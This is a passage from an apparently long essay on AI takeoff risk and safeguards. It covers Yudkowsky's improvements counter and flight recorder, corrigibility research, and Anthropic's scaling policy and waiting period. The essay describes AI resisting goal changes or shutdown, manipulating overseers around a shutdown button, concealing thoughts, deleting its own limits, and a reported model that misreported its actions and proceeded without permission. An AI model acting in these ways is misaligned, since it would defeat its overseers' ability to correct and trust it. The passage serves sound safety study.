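The other reason is the size of the stakes. A traffic-control AI affects a few million lives, while a superintelligence could affect billions. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence matters as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI, because 0.1 per cent of the about six billion people alive in 2001 is six million. Yudkowsky didn't accept strict arithmetic as a general rule, but he thought designers should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

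### From speed to duty

His argument for a duty to prepare has four premises, the last of which he left mostly implicit:

1. An AI can reach the takeoff threshold before its designers finish the safety work.
2. After a hard takeoff, nobody can correct the errors that remain.
3. Early preparation costs little compared with what such an error could destroy.
4. Nobody can reliably tell when the threshold is near.

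It follows that the safety work must be ready before a hard takeoff is even remotely possible.

The first premise rests on Yudkowsky's claim that the threshold for takeoff depends only on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much its designers have taught it about Friendliness. Slow progress on AI doesn't help, because the growing hardware overhang would let a takeoff begin at a lower level of intelligence.

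The growth models support him insofar as none includes a term for safety. In trained models, safety and ability overlap somewhat, since a model that ignores its instructions makes a poor research assistant. But following instructions in ordinary work doesn't show that a system would stay safe after becoming far more capable. Developers can also connect the two deliberately by withholding computing power until safety work catches up.

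Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on its second premise, that an unfriendly AI above human level would probably be a total loss for humanity, even if its keepers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. He set aside the reasons as a different subject, so here he assumes the premise more than he defends it.

The premise also confuses the speed of a takeoff with the power of the resulting AI. If many companies went through a fast takeoff at the same time, other AIs of similar ability might help people contain a faulty one. Yudkowsky cautiously assumed that even then, one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity. That would be terrible, but people could recover from some kinds of severe damage.

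Yudkowsky thought that a wide safety margin might take less work than designers expect. He expected AI to run on reliable hardware, but wanted its Friendliness to survive radiation that flipped individual bits in memory. He reasoned that if one flipped bit could corrupt the AI's goals, those goals probably wouldn't survive a redesign of its whole mind. A self-modifying AI could also write much of the protective code.

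His advice to companies suggests that he didn't expect all preparation to be easy. He recommended that they build each structural safeguard one stage before they needed it, and include only the tenth of the moral content that would do 90 per cent of the job. He conceded that a company following this advice would still have a lot of work to do if a hard takeoff caught it by surprise.

The argument also depends on preparation being effective. Roughly, the expected benefit is p × d × L, where p is the chance of a hard takeoff, d is how much preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe if one happens, and L is the loss. If p is 1 per cent, d is 10 percentage points and L is 8 billion lives, preparation saves 8 million lives on average. But if the designers base their work on a mistaken idea of how AI will be built, d could be zero, and then preparation saves nobody, however large L is.

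The fourth premise has held up well, since neither the published estimates of r nor Anthropic's internal figures settle how near the threshold is.

### Eurisko as a risk

Yudkowsky applied this standard to Eurisko, Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules. He thought Lenat took a real but tiny risk in first switching it on. Eurisko was a new kind of system, and nobody yet knew that its approach to AI was a dead end or that the computers of the time were too weak for human-level intelligence. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the danger, which he found disturbing.

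Lenat's morning reviews could have caught a gradual decline, but not a takeoff that began and finished overnight. Eurisko later stopped improving, but Lenat didn't know it would when he started, so that doesn't settle whether he should have taken precautions.

The case supports only a modest duty, though. Lenat could easily have programmed an automatic stop triggered by an unusual burst of self-modification. Anything more ambitious would probably have been wasted, since Yudkowsky himself held that no one can guarantee anything about a system without general intelligence. Lenat could reasonably have asked whether a takeoff was possible and added a simple safeguard, but it would have been unreasonable to make him wait for a complete theory of Friendliness.

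### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Yudkowsky contrasted this neglect with the care that physicists took during the Manhattan Project. By 1942 its future leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen or the sea's hydrogen and destroy the Earth.

Yudkowsky wrote that before the Trinity test of July 1945, the probability of igniting the atmosphere was "allegedly" three in one million, and that calculations after the test proved ignition was impossible. He took this as a case of people treating even a tiny risk to the planet seriously. Both the probability and the date he gives for the calculations conflict with the historical record.

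The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had spoken to Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above three in one million, and Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and appears to be a slip.

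No known calculation supports either version. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found neither an estimate of the risk in the physicists' report nor results from which to derive one. He had an intermediary ask Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. Decades earlier, when a professor repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe had replied that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

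The physicists also reached their conclusion before the test. Inside Science cites Bethe's recollection that they already knew the atmosphere couldn't ignite. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, credits Emil Konopinski with the demonstration and describes Enrico Fermi's bets on the end of the world, taken hours before the explosion, as a joke. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their report on the calculations in 1946, which may be why Yudkowsky placed the proof after Trinity.

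The physicists' reasoning resembles the argument about whether a chain reaction sustains itself. A fire spreads through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They found that hot air would always radiate away more energy than its nuclear reactions released. Where they were unsure, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, with the same caution as Yudkowsky's bridge engineer. They still mentioned a remote possibility that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

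The corrected story supports checking for a catastrophe before switching a machine on, and it illustrates why the check should come early. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* explains that President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. A new doubt on the morning of the test would have met strong pressure to go ahead.

But the story is poor evidence that people will take precautions against a risk of three in a million, because no one had calculated such a risk. The physicists also understood energy gain and loss well enough to calculate and compare them, and AI designers lack that kind of understanding. Lenat had no equation for working out whether Eurisko was near a threshold, and today's growth models give conflicting answers.

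### Small chances, harsh assumptions and wasted effort

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any demand. Kent applied this reasoning to a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which some people feared might create a particle that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's bound, on its most pessimistic assumptions, allowed 60,000. He calculated that the chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year to match the usual standards for radiation.

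Hardly any designer of a new technology could demonstrate that level of safety. The multiplication can also be used to argue against delay. If the benefits of success with AI could be as large as the losses from failure, as Yudkowsky thought, then a small chance of missing those benefits would also count heavily.

The best reply to this objection is that the case for preparation doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Someone who puts the chance of a hard takeoff at even 1 per cent has an ordinary reason to take precautions, since people insure their houses against less likely losses. The objection still has force for anyone who thinks the chance is one in a billion.

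Harsh assumptions can also make the design problem impossible, as Yudkowsky admitted. He wasn't sure that any programming or training could give lasting goals to a system that was stupid enough when its takeoff began. He also thought that evolving a whole population of AIs would make Friendliness much harder to achieve. In his own table, he comes close to the impossible case by telling designers to assume that a program without general intelligence can begin a takeoff. A bridge engineer stops adding strength at a load set by a building code, but Yudkowsky offered no equivalent limit. He recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little" and warned against giving up on harsh assumptions too early. That's sensible advice, but designers must still decide which assumptions they can safely drop.

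If takeoff is soft, however, designers can learn from failures, and work done too early may be wasted. Yudkowsky's own book is evidence for this objection, since much of it describes goal systems for hand-coded minds rather than trained ones. By 2010 the Singularity Institute had partly accepted the point. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. They therefore recommended starting with work whose benefits compound, such as better forecasting, models of how AI might grow, theories of stable goals, and ways for countries to avoid an arms race.

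The argument for starting safety work early is that AI might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. Starting early is more defensible than waiting for failures or trying to finish every safeguard in advance. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it, and nobody can count on either in a hard takeoff. Working on an early theory, even a wrong one, may still train the people who later find a better one.

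Preparing for a hard takeoff also takes effort away from preparing for other futures. The comparison with a bridge leaves out this tradeoff, because a bridge strong enough for tanks also carries minivans. Yudkowsky told designers not to rely on the world economy or the balance of power to restrain an AI. That may be wise for someone designing an AI's goals, but if the takeoff lasts ten years, the economy and the balance of power will be what a government most needs to manage.

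### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early even if takeoff doesn't happen within hours. Its central claim is that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that human institutions will struggle to keep up.

The claim starts from two growth rates. The effective number of human researchers grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. The amount of work AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because AI software becomes about 10 times as efficient to run and companies multiply their computing power by about 2.5. If AI matched the research effort of all the world's scientists and these trends continued, it would be doing about 625 times that much two years later.

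The argument allows for limits on electricity and chips. Even if AI never sped up its own development, its research effort would grow about 100-billion-fold over the decade, or slightly more than tenfold a year. With a self-reinforcing software loop, which the paper considers about as likely as not, growth would average about 40-fold a year. The case for preparing can therefore hold even if r is below 1 and no lasting intelligence explosion happens.

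The argument depends on the assumption that thinking is what limits progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates show how little anyone knows about whether thinking can replace experiments, even in AI research. A century of progress in a decade is possible, but the growth rates alone don't show that it is likely.

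To show what such a pace would mean, the paper compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The Second World War, from its outbreak to the atomic bomb, lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they eventually made.

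If everything sped up equally, history would just run faster. The danger is that people's thinking and many official procedures wouldn't speed up with the technology. The paper compares this to living through the whole century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

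Yudkowsky worried that programmers would have no time to correct an AI's goals. The worry here is that, even if the AI does what its makers intended, governments and the public will have too little time to make good decisions about issues such as new weapons, the concentration of power in whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Mistakes in these decisions would be hard to reverse, which is a weaker and more plausible premise than Yudkowsky's claim that no one could correct mistakes in an AI's goals.

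The preparations also differ, and include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make decisions, and removing rules that would stop governments from using them. Most of these would also be useful in a slow takeoff, which partly answers the objection to preparing for only one scenario. But a longer list of problems divides people's effort further.

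*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers which problems can wait for superintelligent AI to help solve them. Some can't, either because they will arrive before that help does or because they can only be solved in advance. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it.

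## Safeguards the programmers were asked to build in

Yudkowsky turned his case for early preparation into specific instructions, starting with the kind of automatic stop that Lenat could have added to Eurisko.

### Controlled ascent

In a controlled ascent, an AI temporarily slows its self-improvement so that its programmers can catch up on safety. Yudkowsky proposed triggering this with an "improvements counter". In his example, a primitive program like Eurisko makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. An improvement might be a new heuristic, a better version of an old one, a useful change to a setting or a discovery. If the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, the simplest version of the counter pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts the program down.

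A better version of the limit counts only the improvements that no programmer has validated. A programmer who has been watching the system presses a button to approve every improvement made up to, say, half an hour earlier. If the team does this every evening, the system will never reach the limit on ordinary days. The team can also let a burst of 10,000 improvements an hour continue while they watch, as long as someone keeps pressing the button.

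Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme. For a young AI that can understand a goal but doesn't yet know all of its own code, he proposed three limits on unvalidated improvements:

- At 50,000, the AI's own goals tell it to stop improving itself and call the programmers.
- At 51,000, its goals tell it to save its state and shut down.
- At 51,050, separate emergency code shuts it down.

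The gap between the first two limits allows for learning processes that run automatically. He also suggested an early alert at 10,000.

The table assumes that the programmers are away and nobody validates anything. It compares a system that makes a steady 4,000 improvements a day with one that starts at the normal 1,000 a day but doubles its rate every hour. The last two rows apply only if the system fails to stop at 50,000.

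| Unvalidated improvements | Steady 4,000 a day | 1,000 a day, doubling hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (alert) | after 2.5 days | after 7.4 hours |
| 50,000 (stop improving) | after 12.5 days | after 9.7 hours |
| 51,000 (shutdown by the AI's own goal) | 6 hours later | 1 minute 43 seconds later |
| 51,050 (emergency shutdown) | 18 minutes later | 5 seconds later |

The steady system stops just before the end of a two-week holiday. The accelerating one could start at nine in the evening and stop before seven the next morning, and the early alert would give a sleeping programmer a little over two hours to respond. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the counter after every improvement because an accelerating system can make many improvements in an hour. An hourly check would show about 31,000 improvements after nine hours and about 61,000 after ten, far beyond all three limits.

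He recommended a counter for every self-improving program, however primitive, because it takes only ordinary programming. It is useful even if no takeoff ever comes, since a program left running overnight shouldn't change beyond recognition.

### What the counter misses

On the counter, a new learning method that transforms the whole system counts as one improvement, and so does a slightly better setting. Yudkowsky conceded that the counter would therefore miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of the improvements. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He guessed that it still gave 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort.

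Validation is also weaker than it sounds. At 10,000 improvements an hour, a programmer has about a third of a second for each, which is too little time to examine it. A programmer who presses the button is therefore confirming only that the system as a whole still seems to be behaving well. A harmful change with no visible effect yet would get through.

The AI might also remove the counter. Yudkowsky put the chance of something going wrong relatively high if nothing in the AI's goals explained the limit. A system that rewrites its own code could mistake the limit for a bug and delete it. A somewhat more intelligent one might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and consider whether that was bad.

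He wanted the AI to accept the reason for slowing down. A Friendly AI values self-improvement because it expects to serve people better afterwards. If it changes a great deal without outside guidance, it may end up serving them worse, so at some point further improvement stops being worth pursuing. In his illustration, each step of long-term growth is worth +1,000 to the AI below the first limit, −100 above it and −10,000 above the second. Past improvements keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them. An AI that understood this might also report improvements that the counter wasn't registering.

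Yudkowsky pointed out that controlled ascent is most useful at an intermediate stage, when the AI can accept the programmers' reason for slowing down but couldn't have worked it out alone. An AI that could see the reason for itself could probably handle a fast takeoff anyway. He also doubted that any sensible AI would accept a permanent delay, or a series of temporary ones that it blamed on the programmers losing their nerve. The AI would then decide when the pause ended, even if the programmers still had good reason to worry.

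### Goals the programmers can correct

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist any change to them. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. Judged by the AI's present goals, preventing the deletion is better, because otherwise its future self will pursue only two of the three.

His solution was to have the AI treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' statements as evidence, much as a scientist treats measurements. In his worked example, the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It believes that programmers usually approve of Friendly actions and nearly always object to unFriendly ones, but occasionally make mistakes. Approval raises its confidence to 99.86 per cent, while an objection makes it 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unFriendly. Silence also raises its confidence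 that the action is Friendly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky showed this with an imaginary AI that learns to love its "mommy and daddy" and decides to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. A version with fixed goals ignores his protests. A second version, whose goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, offers to rewire his brain. A third accepts that he knows better, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. Only the fourth asks before acting, because it has been wrong before and a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest.

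The third and fourth versions differ in how they act before anyone corrects them. An AI that treats its goals as hypotheses is willing to accept a correction, but it also has to act cautiously enough for the correction to arrive in time.

Yudkowsky also expected the programmers' answers to stop being useful as evidence at a point he called the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, an AI understands its programmers well enough to predict everything they would tell it. If it knows that they will object to an action, it is already 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unFriendly, and hearing the objection does not make it any surer. He hoped that such an AI would follow the objections it predicted, provided that the programmers would have had valid reasons for them.

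If an AI's method for deciding which reasons are valid is faulty, knowing perfectly what its programmers would say won't repair it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted programmers to give the AI the ability to recognise flaws in the structure of its goal system while they could still change it from outside. A controlled ascent, in which the AI pauses its self-improvement to consult the programmers, also has to happen before the AI can fully predict their advice, because after that waiting for the advice gains the AI nothing.

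### An AI that does not resist correction

Yudkowsky later worked on the same problem more formally with three colleagues. In *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), they call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. It must let its makers change it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve its makers' control when it modifies itself or builds another AI, which is the hardest requirement to check in a seed AI.

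Soares and colleagues reject the idea that uncertainty about goals is enough to make an AI accept correction. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and eager to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it doubts only how to follow the rule and not the rule itself. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in 2001, when he wrote that an AI should see its whole goal system as the work of fallible people. Fourteen years later, Soares and colleagues were still "not even close" to expressing that kind of self-doubt mathematically.

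They studied a simpler problem, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI gets one payoff for doing its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. In this invented example, its normal work is worth 100 and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The AI can manipulate them to change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 90. The table gives the expected payoff for each choice.

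| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them from pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the AI does best by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the AI does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. The AI leaves the programmers alone only when the payoffs for shutting down and continuing to run are so close that manipulation wouldn't leave it better off. In this example, the shutdown payoff must be between 77.5 and 102.5.

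Matching the payoffs doesn't make the AI protect the button, though. Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it would reduce the value of the AI's work by 1. The AI expects 100 if it leaves the button broken and 99.5 if it repairs it, so it leaves it broken. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up any of that value to put a button in its successor. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, even for this small problem.

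Yudkowsky's counter has a similar weakness. Each step of growth below the limit is worth +1,000 to the AI, and the AI stays below the limit if the programmers keep validating. An AI that valued growth for its own sake would therefore have a reason to look harmless so that they kept validating. An AI that valued growth only as a way of serving people would have no such reason, but the counter exists partly in case the programmers have failed to build one.

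Penalising deception wouldn't stop an AI from manipulating people, according to Soares and colleagues, because the AI would look for ways of influencing them that fell outside the definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also thought that failing to make an AI corrigible was probably reason enough to abandon a project. By that standard, it isn't clear that anyone building a highly autonomous AI today should continue. However, *Corrigibility* analyses agents that maximise an explicit payoff. Its results may not apply to trained models, which don't clearly work that way.

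*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that researchers have made little progress since 2015 in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. It also argues for correctable goals even in an AI that works exactly as planned, because its developers might change their minds, for instance if the AI helped moral philosophers make progress.

### Slow early stages and human company

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, didn't expect anyone to find a guaranteed design. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, look instead for ways to improve the odds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like a person's.) They propose, among other measures, keeping the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with a great deal of human involvement.

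They set no numerical limit. They want the AI to have a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AIs about changes to itself, because they think it is less likely to go wrong that way than if it works alone. They accept that this would slow it down. The proposal covers some of what the counter misses, since a person who discusses a change with the AI can judge its quality, while the counter only tracks the number of changes. But the proposal relies on the AI to identify which changes matter.

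Goertzel and Pitt also propose that players in a shared game world teach OpenCog, their open-source AI system, by rewarding or correcting it and explaining why. The lessons would match its stage of development, so it would learn about sharing before abstract ideas of justice. Later, a community of AIs with similar ethics could correct any member that started to go wrong, preferably by inspecting its thoughts. They admit that a hard takeoff by one member could leave the others powerless, so this safeguard depends partly on the takeoff starting slowly.

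They also recommend building advanced AGI sooner rather than later, which is consistent with going slowly once self-improvement begins. They feared that if careful developers waited, people with little interest in ethics would eventually have enough technical infrastructure to rush ahead by brute force. Yudkowsky's worry about growing computing power also favors starting early. Neither argument helps a careful project whose rivals already have that infrastructure.

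Another of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals is in tension with corrigibility. They suggest giving an AI a few stable top goals and embedding each in a network of related ideas, so that the goal's influence would survive even if the goal itself were lost. This protects a good goal from accidental damage but would also make a bad goal harder for the programmers to remove. Goertzel and Pitt consider it an important decision whether the top goals should be changeable at all, and they leave it open.

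### One step in advance

Commercial projects were asked to build each structural safeguard one stage early, and Yudkowsky based the stages on the AI's abilities. An AI needs correctable goals by the time it can resist changes to its goals, or realise that it has a reason to. It needs a way to question the design of its whole goal system by the time it can understand that design. By the time it has any real general intelligence, it needs a well-tested understanding of how people make moral decisions.

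He asked non-profit projects that were deliberately building a seed AI to work two or more stages ahead. He asked less of companies because they have customers to satisfy, and a customer doesn't want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. He mainly wanted companies to keep later improvements possible. Programmers can easily turn a single system of explicit goals into separate automatic drives, but doing the reverse is much harder.

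The rule works only if developers can tell which stage they have reached and the AI doesn't skip one. Developers could reasonably hope for both when people wrote a program piece by piece. But they often discover what a trained model can do only by testing it after training, when it may already have passed the stage they were preparing for.

### A record that nobody can alter

Yudkowsky thought an AI intelligent enough to recognise that its goals had gone wrong might also hide the fact, so he proposed a "flight recorder" that stores every input with its exact timing. If the hardware is completely predictable, programmers can use the recording to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment in its history. They could then search for the moment when it decided to conceal something, however briefly that thought lasted. To avoid detection, the AI would have to hide that thought from every tool people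 might ever invent, as well as from the ones they had at the time.

The record should start with the AI's first version, and neither the AI nor the staff should be able to alter it. Checking all of it would take as much computing as the AI had used in its lifetime, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. People would also have to write the inspection tools without the AI's help. He thought only very well-funded projects could afford a full check, and that it would reduce the programmers' anxiety much more than the actual risk. Other projects could store regular snapshots, or get a cooperative AI to write readable summaries of its thoughts to a file it couldn't change.

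Companies can easily store copies of a trained model, but finding a hidden thought in them is difficult. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a plan to log all critical activity in the company's AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The plan covers the systems' actions more than their thoughts. It also breaks Yudkowsky's rule against fully trusting any tool that the AI under inspection could have influenced. Anthropic recognises this danger and recommends that developers of highly capable AI consider whether their models have manipulated the safety evidence.

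### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The kind of counter Yudkowsky described would record little in a trained model that doesn't rewrite its own code. Anthropic instead looks at AI's effect on its research as a whole. Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

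Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. As in the growth model, making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to double the pace.

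On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what current models had done. A document dated the day before stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true because the document was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research was going.

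The threshold differs from the counter in nearly every respect:

| | Improvements counter | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Changes that no programmer has validated | Whether AI could replace the research staff, or has doubled the pace of progress |
| How often | After every change | In risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Who decides | Code triggers the stop, and programmers lift it | The company's experts assess the risk, and the chief executive and another senior official approve the report |
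| What follows | Self-improvement stops until someone approves | More security, monitoring and testing, and a risk report with outside review |

The threshold measures overall progress, so it can register one large advance that the counter would record as a single improvement. However, a company that reports every few months might respond in time to a takeoff lasting years, but not to the accelerating program in the earlier example, which would pass all its limits overnight. Even gradual acceleration is easy to miss. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so again. Counting expected as well as observed progress helps, but it makes the result depend more on the judgement of people whose company is competing with others.

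Anthropic's executives must share each risk report with the board and a separate trust, and both must approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. At least 200 employees see the full version. Yudkowsky's plan for a takeoff was much more secretive. He wanted any project that found itself in one to call an adviser whom the Singularity Institute hoped to employ. The adviser was to tell no one else, not even Yudkowsky, because he thought the news might cause a worldwide panic.

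The most important difference is that the counter stops self-improvement until a person approves more, while Anthropic's policy lets development continue unless someone decides to stop it. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy went further, committing it to pause whenever it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic has since withdrawn that pledge.

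### A waiting period between models

Later in November 2026, Anthropic adopted something closer to controlled ascent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend on how people build it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

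He also put off the first stage of training the next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The same month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to detect a takeoff first. It also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. But it ends after a fixed time, whereas the counter keeps the system stopped until a person has looked at it. If the programmers find nothing in 14 days because they don't know what to look for, the model can still be put to work. Older models can presumably continue the research during the wait.

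At today's pace, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If a new model takes six months to develop, the wait adds about 8 per cent to the development time. The wait would matter far more if AI could produce its successor in a day. If each new model were also twice as capable as the last, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 doublings a year, or a 17-million-fold gain. A 90-day wait would allow four doublings, or a 16-fold gain.

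## How sure the designers must be

A waiting period gives developers time to look for faults, but they still have to decide how much evidence is enough to go ahead. Yudkowsky and his colleagues originally hoped for something close to mathematical proof that a self-improving AI would keep its goals. Today's developers rely on tests, monitoring and written arguments about risk.

### Oversolving the problem

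In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that designers should "oversolve" the problem of Friendliness, so that they could look back on an easy win with plenty of safety margin. He reasoned that the future always brings at least one surprise, so a design that is only just good enough will probably fail.

He gave no figure for the margin. His ideal was an AI that creates no risk and gives its programmers no good reason for anxiety. Even then, he wanted the programmers to keep a "professionally paranoid awareness" of the risks, however reassuring the evidence. A team could follow this advice and still not know when it had done enough to switch the machine on.

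Amodei's standard is looser but no more exact. He accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, but says that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

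### The wrong aim, or the right aim built badly

An AI can turn out unfriendly because its designers gave it the wrong aim, or because they chose the right aim and failed to build an AI that pursues it. Yudkowsky's book contains examples of both. In an example of the first, an AI that works as designed is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers to work on it. In an example of the second, designers build an AI that cares about people, but it stops caring after a later change reaches only some parts of its code.

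A proof that the code does what its designers specified would rule out the second failure but not the first, a wrong aim. For that, the designers would also need a correct description of what they want. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that human values are extremely complicated, and that people can't see this complexity just by looking inward. They suggested that an AI might learn the values by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains. The designers would then not have to write the description, but they would have no complete specification to check the AI against.

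### Why an AI might keep its goals

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse it, because the killings would be terrible by the values he has now. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI would treat changes to its own code in the same way. An AI that wants to cure diseases can expect that it would cure fewer of them without that goal, so it has a reason to reject any change that would remove the goal. They concluded that designers should look for an AI that prefers to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience to restrain one that doesn't.

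The argument holds only if the AI can correctly predict what each change will do to it. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows its effect. If he thought it was for headaches, he might take it. Similarly, a self-improving AI might make a change to become faster without noticing that it also alters its goals. The argument is therefore a reason to expect an AI to try to preserve its goals, but doesn't guarantee that it would succeed. A young seed AI would be especially likely to make such a mistake.

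The argument also assumes that the AI has fairly definite goals and decides for itself which changes to accept. Neither is clearly true of trained models, whose makers decide how to train the next one. The makers can also mispredict the result. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission, changes that OpenAI presumably did not want.

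If the argument is right that an AI with good goals would protect them from change, an AI with harmful goals would have the same motive, which is why Soares and colleagues wanted AI to accept correction.

### A million changes in a row

Yudkowsky and colleagues distinguished between guaranteeing what an AI will achieve and guaranteeing what it is trying to achieve. Nobody could tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. The researchers hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to achieve, including how it would rewrite itself. Such guarantees are more plausible for software than for events in the outside world because the way computer chips run code is almost perfectly predictable.

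They thought self-modification needed this certainty because its errors might be permanent. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but it might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic error.

If each change independently has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million changes is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000. If p is one in a million, that is about 63 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many disaster-free trials are needed to establish with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than the figure in the first column.

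| Chance of disaster per change | Chance of at least one in a million changes | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
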